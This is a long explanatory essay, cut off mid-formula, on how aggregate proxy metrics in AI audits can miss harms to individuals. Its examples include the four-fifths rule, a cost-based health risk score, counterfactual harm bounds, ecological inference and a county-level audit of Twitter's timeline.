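# Proxy metrics in AI audits and the harms to individuals they miss

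## What an audit metric measures and what it stands in for

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a claim, an expectation or a standard. Auditors examine hiring software for discrimination, medical risk scores for accuracy, and advertising systems for who sees which ads. Some work for the company that built the system, while others are regulators, journalists or academics with no tie to the company. An auditor can rarely follow up every person a system has dealt with, so a quantitative audit usually relies on a few figures computed over a large group. Those figures can be good even when the system seriously harms particular people in the group.

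Suppose a hospital uses software to screen applications for nursing jobs. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the software sends 60 of the men and 50 of the women on to interview. An auditor divides the women's rate by the men's and gets 0.83, so the software passes the usual American cut-off of 0.8. But one of the fifty rejected women has the right licence, which she uploaded as a scanned image, and the software treated the field as blank. A clerk reading her application would have sent her to interview. If the software had done so and rejected another woman instead, the auditor's figure would still be 0.83.

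That 0.83 is an *audit metric*, a number an auditor computes to judge whether a system causes a given kind of harm. It is also an *aggregate indicator*, a figure computed over many people, such as an average, a rate or a regional total. The *unit of analysis*, what each data point stands for, is a single application here; in other audits it is a person, an ad impression, a job or a county. The auditor wants to know whether women lose work because they are women. That is hard to observe, so she relies on a *proxy*, something measured in its place, and counts who got past a screen.

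The woman with the scanned licence has suffered an *individual harm*, meaning that the system left her worse off than she would have been under a stated alternative. The alternative must be stated because the size of the harm depends on it. She lost a guaranteed interview if the alternative is the clerk, but a 55% chance of one if it is a lottery for the same 110 places.

People in the field disagree about what counts as an "audit". In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) takes a broad definition from a recent MIT Press book but suggests that a check by the product's own team is better called an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) insist on an independent assessment of a specific system, deployed or nearly so, with documented findings. Poor proxy metrics are a problem under either definition, since an independent auditor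 can choose one as easily as a product team can.

### From a harm to a number

An auditor starts by naming a harm, and any harm she doesn't name is excluded from the start. An audit for sex discrimination would not have found the fault with the scanned licence because, as far as the example shows, that fault has nothing to do with sex. Other harms are hard to put in a form that an auditor can check. Diakopoulos notes that some become visible only over a long period, so a check made at one moment would miss them.

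Next, the auditor needs an observable sign of the harm. She uses the software's decisions because they are on file, whereas nobody records the job a rejected applicant would have got. An applicant who passes the screen and then meets a hostile interviewer therefore looks like a success, and someone who read the advertisement but gave up before applying doesn't appear in the data.

An audit's unit of analysis can also hide what happens to individuals. If each data point is an application, one woman whom the software rejects for twenty jobs looks the same as twenty women whom it rejects once each. Data recorded only by hospital don't show individual applicants.

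The audit then combines individual cases into one figure. A selection rate shows what share of applicants were selected, but not who they were. It also counts every rejection equally, whether the applicant had another offer or was about to lose her home.

A threshold determines whether a metric's value counts as acceptable, and people can miss a lot because they stop looking once a system passes. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, borrow terms from safety engineering that help here. An *attribute* is an observable property of a system, a *measure* puts a number on it, and a *criterion* sets the limit of what is acceptable. A breach of the criterion can signal a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to harm. *Harm* is something bad that happens in a person's life. On this account, a metric gives evidence of a hazard, but showing that someone was harmed requires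 separate evidence. A metric within its limits also doesn't establish that nobody was harmed.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 in the nursing example comes from American employment law. An *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, and its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures date from 1978. As EEOC (2024) words the *four-fifths rule* there, federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and a ratio above it as no such evidence. For the hospital the sum is

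50% ÷ 60% = 0.83,

which is a pass. With 47 women through instead of 50 the ratio would be 0.78, and the software would fail. The same data look rather worse from the other end, incidentally. The software rejected 50% of the women and 40% of the men, so a woman's chance of rejection was a quarter higher than a man's.

The drafters allowed for exceptions to the rule. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap might not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider the procedure's results over a longer period or where it is used elsewhere.

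The guidelines' less well-known "bottom line" provision covers hiring in stages. Suppose another employer's software passes 50 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.63. Interviewers then hire 40 of those women and 48 of those men, so the overall rates are 40% and 48%, and the ratio is 0.83 again. The agencies will then usually not expect the employer to examine the software separately, or take action over it. The interviewers' decisions raised the overall ratio but did not help the 50 women the software had already rejected.

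In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* set out how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. Federal policy has since turned against this approach. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact (liability for unequal outcomes regardless of the employer's likely intent) are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The next month, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations. The National Law Review reported that an EEOC agenda projected final action in November 2026 on rescinding part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The proposed rescission went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

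The arithmetic will probably remain in use after the guidelines are gone. In *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026), experts told employers not to treat the change as permission to drop adverse-impact analysis.

### Outcome, person and exposure

A proxy can stand in for different kinds of things, so an auditor who wants to know how a metric might mislead her should ask what it measures and what it stands in for.

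An audit metric may stand in for the outcome of interest. For example, a health system wants to know how much care a patient needs, but looks instead at how much the patient's care costs.

A proxy in an audit may stand in for a fact about a person, such as their race. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, observe that in many settings an address is enough to predict someone's race fairly accurately. Auditors who have no record of race use addresses to infer it, and they will be wrong about anyone whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours.

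An audit metric may also stand in for exposure, meaning who came into contact with the system and how often. For example, an advertising platform counts impressions, but a thousand impressions may be a thousand people who saw an ad once or a hundred people who saw it ten times.

The developer can make these swaps when choosing what the system should predict, and the auditor can make them when choosing what to check. If both choose the same proxy, the audit is close to worthless on that point, because the system will look accurate when measured against the same misleading proxy it was built to predict. In one well-documented case, the proxy stands in for the outcome.

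### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex conditions dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year in the United States in the late 2010s. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, scores and later medical records for one such tool in live use, data that outside researchers seldom see.

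The main sample held 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, age, sex and past costs but not race, to produce a risk score. The score predicted the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile went forward for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the patient's doctor received the file and a prompt to consider enrolment.

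Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score for calibration. Write R for the score, Y for some outcome, and B and W for Black and white patients. The score is calibrated across the two groups when

E[Y | R, B] = E[Y | R, W],

that is, when patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. With cost as Y, the equation roughly held. At the median score Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995; in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who had asked only whether the software predicted what its makers built it to predict would have passed it.

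The equation did not hold when Y was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score as measured by blood pressure, blood sugar control, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

Both results can be true because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than other patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. The researchers point to distance and transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and doctors' own treatment of Black patients, but can't say how much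 each contributes. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing." If it predicts cost correctly under these conditions, it must understate the needs of Black patients.

To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They swapped a white patient above the enrolment line with a Black patient below it whenever the white patient was healthier, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward for enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%.

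This number is often cited without the method behind it. Ragnedda and Ruiu, for instance, present it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The original researchers tested that replacement separately, by training new models on the hospital's data, and the change was smaller. The group with the highest predicted risk was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Changing the target alone still nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It depends on diagnoses, and people who see doctors less often presumably have more undiagnosed illness, so the true gap may have been wider than the measured one.

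The doctors involved corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled places at random among patients with similar scores.

The study describes one product as it stood about a decade ago. The product's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Later researchers have used the case to test new methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), for example, tried a method for detecting a distorted outcome on the same problem, using only 1,024 patient records.

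There is some dispute over what kind of failure this was. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, so the remedy has to be an ethical review of what each variable stands for. That seems right about a check against cost but too strong in general, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with an ordinary calibration test. They needed a second outcome to test against and a reason to doubt the first. Ragnedda and Ruiu demand that auditors name the proxies in use and explain why they represent the underlying goal, which would have given a reason to doubt cost.

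Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a similar case in Latin America, where a national system scores 3.9 million children for risk of harm using 280 variables from administrative records. An audit finished in 2020 but never released found that the system worked in practice as a poverty detector. Across their evaluations, Galdon Clavell and Magaard repeatedly found targets that had been chosen because they were predictable, with too little thought for whether they were valid.

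### What researchers have proposed to measure

Rismani and colleagues searched the research literature to find out how often anyone checks that a metric tracks the harm it stands for. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers, most published between 2017 and 2023. Each measure was proposed to assess whether an AI system follows some ethical principle. For each one, they recorded which part of the system it examines and what harm it is supposed to indicate.

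Of the 791 measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output, with some overlap. Only 25.4% assess the interaction between the output and the people using it. Among the fairness measures, by far the largest group, 87.5% assess the model or the output. The reviewers found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm users later experienced. Their example is the HONEST score, the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content, which doesn't measure who read the completions or how they were affected.

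Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with a stated threshold, and few of the papers behind those discussed where it should be set. The reviewers describe the four-fifths rule as a heuristic that practitioners use because exact parity between groups is rarely feasible. None of the papers explained how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although many of the harms build up gradually.

The review covers measures that computing researchers published up to early 2024, which may differ from those working auditors use. Sorting the measures by harm also took a good deal of judgement, mostly by one person. The main finding is that tests are missing, not that measures failed them, so some of these measures may follow harm closely. The health-care score shows why that needs checking, because cost and illness are strongly correlated across patients as a whole, but this did not protect the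 people for whom the correlation did not hold.

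## When an average improves and some people are made worse off

In the hospital risk score case, the auditor's problem was a poor stand-in for illness. But an auditor who measures the right outcome can still miss people a system hurts, because an average can improve while some people in it end up worse off.

Suppose a benefits office starts using software instead of clerks to check claims, and the share of claimants paid late falls from 10% to 8%. An auditor who looks at this rate will correctly report an improvement. But the clerks might have paid some of that 8% on time, and the two percentages don't show how many.

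### Worse off than what

The comparison that defines individual harm is also the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, and Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned it into a formula. Harm in this sense is *counterfactual*, meaning that it depends on what would have happened if things had gone differently. Write U for how well off she is after the action, and U\* for how well off she would have been under the stated alternative (the *default*). The harm to her is

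max(0, U\* − U),

which is zero if the action left her no worse off. Since nobody knows U\* for certain, the formula averages over the outcomes the default might have produced, given what happened in her case. Benefit is the same thing with U and U\* swapped, and across a population

average change in welfare = average benefit − average harm.

An auditor who reports only the average effect can't tell a small benefit with no harm from a large benefit with nearly as much harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Four in five patients survive with either drug. The first drug kills nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered without treatment, which is 10% of everyone treated.

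As with the rejected nurse, the answer depends on the default. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when judging whether a medicine did harm, and standard clinical practice when judging whether a negligent doctor did. In the benefits office, a vendor who compares the software with leaving the claims unprocessed will find no harm. A claimants' group that compares it with a rival product that pays everyone on time will find that the vendor's software harmed all of the 8%.

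Comparing the software with the office's previous practice seems like the natural default for an audit, but it misses harms that the software continues. If the clerks always paid one group of claimants late and the software does the same, the audit would count nobody in that group as harmed.

Even with the default settled, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. If the office left a randomly chosen half of its claims with the clerks, it would get a reliable late-payment rate for each system, but it wouldn't learn what the other system would have done with any particular claim.

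### How many people could be worse off

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what can be learned from such a trial about the *fraction negatively affected*, the share of people whose outcome is worse with a change than it would have been without it. The data usually can't determine its exact value, but they limit it to a range. Finding that range is called *partial identification*.

Let p0 be the rate of bad outcomes without the system and p1 the rate with it. Every claimant belongs to one of four types: late with both the clerks and the software, late with neither, late only with the clerks (the software helped her), or late only with the software (it harmed her). Let h be the share of claimants who are harmed.

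Everyone the software harmed is late with the software, so h can't exceed p1. Everyone it harmed would have been on time with the clerks, so h can't exceed 1 − p0 either. For the lower limit, consider all the people who are late with the software. Those it didn't harm would have been late with the clerks too, and they can't make up more than p0 of all claimants. The rest, at least p1 − p0, are people it harmed. Together,

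max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ h ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

With p0 at 10% and p1 at 8%, the software may have harmed anything from 0% to 8% of claimants. For 10,000 claimants, the two extremes look like this:

| Type of claimant | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Late under both systems | 800 | 0 |
| Late only with the clerks (helped) | 200 | 1,000 |
| Late only with the software (harmed) | 0 | 800 |
| On time under both | 9,000 | 8,200 |

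Both columns give late-payment rates of exactly 10% and 8%, so no trial, however large, could tell them apart from those rates alone. The right-hand column is far-fetched because it requires the software to pay on time everyone the clerks would have paid late, and a claim that is hard for a clerk is often hard for a program too. But even if delays under the two systems were unrelated, the software would still harm 90% × 8% = 7.2% of claimants. Software can also fail on cases that a person would find easy, like the scanned nursing licence.

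Suppose that half the claimants apply online and half on paper. Late payments fell from 18% to 6% among online claimants and rose from 2% to 10% among paper claimants. The overall rates are still 10% and 8%. But among paper claimants, h is at least 10% − 2% = 8%. Since they are half of all claimants, the software harmed at least 4% of all claimants.

The upper limit is still 8% overall, the average of 10% in one half and 6% in the other. A breakdown lowers the upper limit only if p0 and p1 add up to more than 100% in some group and less than 100% in another. So when bad outcomes are uncommon, more detail about people can prove that a system harmed some of them, but it can't rule out harm.

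These limits assume that p0 is the rate the same people would have had without the software. A randomised trial estimates that rate, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't if, for example, claims became simpler in the meantime. The limits also assume that what the system does to one person doesn't change the outcome for another. That is reasonable for late payments but not for hiring, where applicants compete for a fixed number of places.

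### Narrowing the range

Kallus extends the online-and-paper calculation to any set of recorded characteristics, or *covariates*. Let p0(x) and p1(x) be the rates of bad outcomes among people with characteristics x. The limits become

lower limit = average of max(0, p1(x) − p0(x)),
upper limit = average of min(p1(x), 1 − p0(x)),

with the averages taken over everyone in the study. Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits the data allow. They meet at a single value only if, for practically everyone, the characteristics predict the outcome under at least one of the two systems with certainty. In a simulation with uninformative characteristics, the range ran from 0% to 50%. It closed in on 25% as the characteristics became more predictive.

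The paper's real-world example is a French experiment that compared three kinds of help for unemployed people: standard benefits, counselling from a public agency and counselling from private firms. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling slightly raised the average re-employment rate, so a policymaker might well make the change, especially if it saved money.

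Without covariates, the lower limit on the fraction negatively affected by this change was 0, so the data were consistent with no harm. With covariates recorded before the programmes began, the limit rose above 0 and stayed there after allowing for sampling error. The same happened for moves from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. Some people must therefore have stayed unemployed who would have found work under the other arrangement. The covariates weren't especially informative, which suggests that an auditor doesn't need unusually good data to show that harm occurred.

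An analyst has to estimate p0(x) and p1(x), and may do it badly. In a large randomised trial where the analyst knows each person's chance of getting each programme, poor estimates make the range from Kallus's method too wide but not wrong.

The method can't identify which individuals were harmed, for the same reason it can't give an exact number. Kallus suggests looking first at people whose characteristics are associated with a worse average result, though subgroup breakdowns also have limits.

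Unlike people who evaluate job counselling, software auditors can rerun a program on old cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) uses this to estimate harm before anyone deploys the system. The tools it studies give an expert a shortlist of possible answers, such as diagnoses, and require her to choose from it. These tools can raise experts' average accuracy, but they do harm when an expert who would have been right on her own gets the answer wrong with the tool.

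Suppose an expert working alone got 80 of 100 cases right. An auditor runs the tool on the same cases and finds that it would have left the right answer off the shortlist in 5 of those 80. Choosing only from the shortlist, the expert would have got those 5 wrong, so the tool does harm in at least 5% of cases.

To say more, the auditor needs an assumption about the cases where the right answer is on the list. If a shortlist containing the right answer never leads an expert to miss an answer she would have found alone, the harm is exactly 5%, but no experiment can verify that assumption. Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker assumption that an experiment can test: as long as the right answer is on the list, shortening the list doesn't lower experts' success rate. Suppose the shortlist would have contained the right answer in 15 of the expert's 20 failures. With the tool, she would fail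 in at most 15 of the cases where the right answer is listed, but she might have got all of those right alone, so the harm is between 5% and 20%.

When the researchers applied their method to predictions from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A designer who wants to keep harm low may have to accept a less accurate tool.

### When one path helps and another harms

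A system can affect the same person in several ways. The benefits software might check claims faster than the clerks did but also send more requests for extra documents. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) splits the fraction negatively affected into parts, one for each way the system affects people.

They compare three situations: the old system, the new system with document requests kept as they would have been under the old one, and the new system in full. *Direct* harm means a person is worse off in the second situation than in the first. *Indirect* harm means she is worse off in the third than in the second. *Total* harm means she is worse off in the third than in the first.

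Total harm needn't equal the sum of direct and indirect harm. Suppose half the claimants would be paid on time in the first situation, late in the second and on time in the third, while the other half would be paid late, then on time, then late. Nobody is worse off in the third situation than in the first, so total harm is zero, but direct harm affects the first half and indirect harm the second. An auditor who looked only at the total would miss that the office could pay the second half on time by sparing them the extra requests.

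Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered low-income families housing vouchers by lottery so that they could move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that the programme improved adults' mental health on average. The new estimates of the share of adults whose mental health it worsened are as follows:

| Kind of harm | Estimated range | Range allowing for sampling error |
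|---|---|---|
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |
| Direct (not through neighbourhood poverty) | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Indirect (through neighbourhood poverty) | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |

The indirect range is too wide to be very useful. The direct range looks more informative, since it implies that causes other than neighbourhood poverty harmed more than a quarter of adults, but it relies on a strong assumption. Although a lottery allocated the vouchers, families chose where to live. To separate the two paths, the researchers must therefore assume that their covariates capture everything that influenced both the neighbourhood and the adult's mental health, which they don't need to assume for the total.

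All three figures also count a person as harmed if her score on the distress scale worsened at all, so a third of adults doing worse could mean a great deal of suffering or very little.

### The case against counterfactual harm

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Harm* that ignoring size in this way makes the measure a bad guide to decisions. They consider a rule under which doctors switch from the current treatment to a new one if the switch would benefit at least as many patients as it would harm.

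1. Doctors often choose among more than two treatments, and outcomes often come in more than two grades.
2. In such cases the rule can favour B over A, C over B, and A over C.
3. A rule for decisions should not go round in a circle, because it can then lead to choices that nobody can defend.
4. So the rule is inadequate as a guide to decisions when outcomes have several grades.

The second step is arithmetic. They illustrate it with an invented example about tuberculosis, in which they rank six outcomes from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6).

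| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One sixth die (1); five sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | Half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); half recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths develop multiple-drug-resistant tuberculosis (3); one sixth recover without side effects (6) |

Between a half and two thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and the rest do worse, so the doctor switches to strong antibiotics. Between a half and two thirds also do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, so she switches again. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than they would have with no treatment.

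This happens because the rule counts patients without measuring how much each gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a numerical value, or *utility*, and compare averages. That always produces a consistent order, but the order depends on the values, and somebody still has to decide how bad each outcome is. One plausible-looking set of values puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another exactly reverses the order.

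The first step limits where the argument applies. If outcomes are either good or bad, and harm and benefit count equally, the number of people helped minus the number harmed measures the same thing as the change in the average, so no circle can arise. The rule would then be safe to use for late payments, but it would provide no information beyond the average.

The best reply disputes the third step. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) point out in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that someone who cares about harm ranks results together with what would have happened otherwise. She treats "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" as different items, so her three choices don't form a circle. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences can satisfy all the standard axioms of rational choice. The circle appears only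 if an observer drops the alternatives and reads three separate choices as a ranking of three treatments. A doctor who considers all the options together also gets a consistent ranking, although the order of two treatments may then depend on the third.

That answers the charge of incoherence, but a clinic that switched after each trial would still end up with the weak antibiotics, because its default changed every time. If the clinic compares each drug with no treatment, only the strong antibiotics pass. A company that tests each software release only against the previous one could have the same problem.

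Many people think that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, and would count harms more heavily. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object with an example from Russian roulette, in which the player chooses between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death. If a life saved by choosing the 1 in 7 chance counts half as much as a life saved by choosing the 1 in 6 chance, and the two outcomes are independent, then the 1 in 6 chance comes out as the better choice, which is absurd.

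Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release defendants or impose cash bail. Bail would prevent a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and cause one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the 12%, because the state's own action would have harmed them. Koch and colleagues seem right that the proper weights depend on the setting, so an auditor can't get the weights from the mathematics.

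A trial will not settle the matter either. Koch and colleagues accept that, with two options, any weighting whose average can be calculated exactly from a trial leads to the same decisions as an ordinary comparison of outcomes. Anyone who wants to weigh harm more heavily has to work with a range of possible averages or make untestable assumptions.

### Choosing a policy and describing what it did

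All of these objections concern choices between policies. The choice can be hard even when everyone knows the numbers. In a much-debated example from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It kills no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%. If no one can tell in advance which men it would save and which it would kill, each man's chance of survival is still better with the treatment.

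Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, look for the change that most improves the average while keeping the worst-case harm below a cap that the policymaker sets. If there isn't enough treatment for everyone, they would treat the women first.

When an outcome is either good or bad, they generally rank groups by average gain divided by the maximum harm consistent with the data. In one of their examples, a treatment raises the success rate from 15% to 65% in one group and from 55% to 95% in another. The first group gains more, 50 points against 40. But by the upper limit worked out earlier, the treatment could harm up to 15% of the first group and only 5% of the second. The second group therefore ranks higher, with a score of 8 against 3.3.

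This caution can block a change that would have met the cap, because the actual harm may be smaller than the worst case. Under a cap of 5% on the share of people harmed, the benefits office could not switch everyone to the software, because as many as 8% might be harmed. If the software would actually have harmed only 4%, the cap would have kept some claimants waiting unnecessarily. Whether any benefit to others can justify the harm is a separate ethical question.

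An auditor who describes what a system has already done faces fewer of these difficulties. She compares one system with one stated default and doesn't have to rank anything, so the argument about circular rankings doesn't apply. She also doesn't have to decide how much a harm should weigh against a benefit. She still has to give a range instead of a single number and say how serious the outcome is.

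Such a description can also help an individual. With the software, 10% of paper claimants are paid late, and it harmed at least 8% of all paper claimants. So at least eight in ten of their late payments would have arrived on time under the clerks, which is strong evidence for a paper claimant who seeks compensation. The pooled figures are consistent with any share from none to all.

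## Regional figures and what they can say about residents

The benefits office could tell which claimants had applied on paper, but many auditors have less information. They may know what share of each county's residents did badly and what share belong to a minority, but not whether these are the same people. They then have to rely on *ecological inference*, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data about their areas or groups. The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a pattern across areas also holds among the people who live in them.

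### Robinson's immigrants

The classic demonstration uses the 1930 US census. In 1950, Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, calculated the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that immigrants were more likely to be illiterate. For individuals aged 10 and over it was 0.118: 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country. But across the states, the correlation between the share of immigrants and the share of illiterate people was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy. (In 2011, Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data and corrected the figure to −0.46, so the sign stands.)

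The sign flips because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Two invented states with 1,000 people each show how this works:

| | State with many immigrants | State with few immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Illiterate immigrants | 30 of 300 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Illiterate native-born people | 14 of 700 (2%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All illiterate people | 44 of 1,000 (4.4%) | 110 of 1,000 (11%) |

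Immigrants are more often illiterate than their neighbours in both states, yet the state with more immigrants has less illiteracy.

Robinson worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related. Rearranged, the formula is

individual correlation = a × correlation between areas + b × average correlation within areas,

where the weights a and b depend on how strongly the two characteristics cluster by area. State totals reveal only the correlation between areas. In the 1930 data that part was negative, but the part within states was positive and larger.

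### What a county total rules out

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas are not valid substitutes for correlations between individuals. But area totals still limit what can be true of residents, and in 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to calculate those limits.

Suppose a social media platform has 1,000 users in a county, 600 of them Black and 400 white. It gives 550 of the 1,000 unusually wide exposure, which makes them "amplified" users. Let x be the Black share of users and y the amplified share. Let b be the share of Black users who are amplified and w the share of white users who are. Then

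x × b + (1 − x) × w = y.

Since w can't be below 0 or above 1, b must satisfy

max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ b ≤ min(1, y / x).

With x at 60% and y at 55%, the Black rate is between (55 − 40) ÷ 60 = 25% and 55 ÷ 60 = 92%, and the same calculation puts the white rate between 0% and 100%. If all 400 white users are amplified, only 150 Black users are, whereas if no white users are, 550 Black users must be. The county total is therefore consistent with anything from a 75-percentage-point advantage for white users to a 92-point advantage for Black users.

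Totals for smaller areas can narrow the range if Black and white users tend to live in different areas. Suppose the county consists of two towns with 500 users each. The first has 480 Black users and 20 white users, and 250 of the 500 are amplified. At least 230 of those 250 must be Black, because the town has only 20 white users. The second town has 120 Black users and 380 white users, with 300 amplified, so anywhere from 0 to 120 of the amplified users there could be Black. Between 230 and 370 of the county's 600 Black users are therefore amplified, or 38% to 62%.

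Separation helps much less with small minorities. In a county that is 95% white, with 55% of users amplified, the white rate must lie between 53% and 58%, but the Black rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The small minority is often the group whose treatment the auditor most wants to check.

### The audit of Twitter's Home Timeline

*County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the algorithm that ranks posts gave some racial groups more visibility than others. Twitter did not ordinarily collect its users' race, so the team had to work from totals like these. Some auditors guess each person's race from a surname and address, but this team used counties because the Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of each one.

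The audit covered everyone who posted a tweet between 1 and 9 September 2021 and whom the team could place in the United States, tens of millions of people. The team assigned each user to the county where that person had logged in most often during two weeks in August. An *impression* is one showing of a tweet in a reader's Home Timeline, and the team did not count repeat impressions by the same reader. They included only readers whose timeline the algorithm had ranked. Since people with more followers and more tweets get more impressions, they adjusted for both:

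normalised impressions = unique impressions ÷ ((1 + tweets) × (1 + followers)).

An *amplified user* is one with more normalised impressions than the median US user. The Census listed 3,219 counties, but the team could not place any users in 120 of them, which left 3,099.

For each racial group, the study fitted a straight line, Y = α + βX, where X is the group's share of a county's population and Y is the share of the county's users who are amplified. It fitted each line twice, once weighting all counties equally and once weighting them by their number of Twitter users.

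| Group and weighting | Coefficient β | 95% confidence interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, weighted | 0.0524 | 0.0322 to 0.0726 | 0.0083 |
| Black, unweighted | 0.0593 | 0.0358 to 0.0827 | 0.0079 |
| White, weighted | −0.1451 | −0.1609 to −0.1294 | 0.0954 |
| White, unweighted | −0.0660 | −0.0862 to −0.0458 | 0.0131 |

In the weighted figures, the share of amplified users was about half a percentage point higher in a county whose population was 10 points more Black, and about one and a half points lower in a county that was 10 points more white. The fitted line accounted for under 1% of the variation between counties (R²) for the Black share and under 10% for the white share. Because the data points are counties, a low R² doesn't mean that differences between individual users were small.

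Belli and colleagues report in the text that the size of a county's Black population is not significantly associated with amplification, but in their table both intervals for the Black share are entirely above zero. The width of the weighted interval implies a standard error of about 0.010, which puts the coefficient about five standard errors from zero. A calculation from R² and the number of counties also gives about five, so the table is consistent and the sentence in the text looks like a mistake. They can't have meant that the effect was too small to matter, because they call the result for the white share statistically significant, and its unweighted coefficient is about the same size.

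Both results may be less certain than they appear in the table. Flynn, Guha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Algorithmic Fairness in Space-Time* that neighbouring areas tend to resemble each other, while common bias metrics assume independent data points. Ignoring this can produce too many false alarms. If neighbouring counties are similar, 3,099 of them provide less evidence than 3,099 unrelated ones would.

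A second analysis split the counties at the median share of each group and compared the distributions of amplification in the two halves. The distance between the distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), was 0.17 for the Black share and 0.19 for the white share. This distance has no sign, so it can't show which half did better.

It is tempting to read β as the gap between Black users and everyone else. That would be correct if each group's rate were the same in every county, since then

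Y = bX + w(1 − X) = w + (b − w)X,

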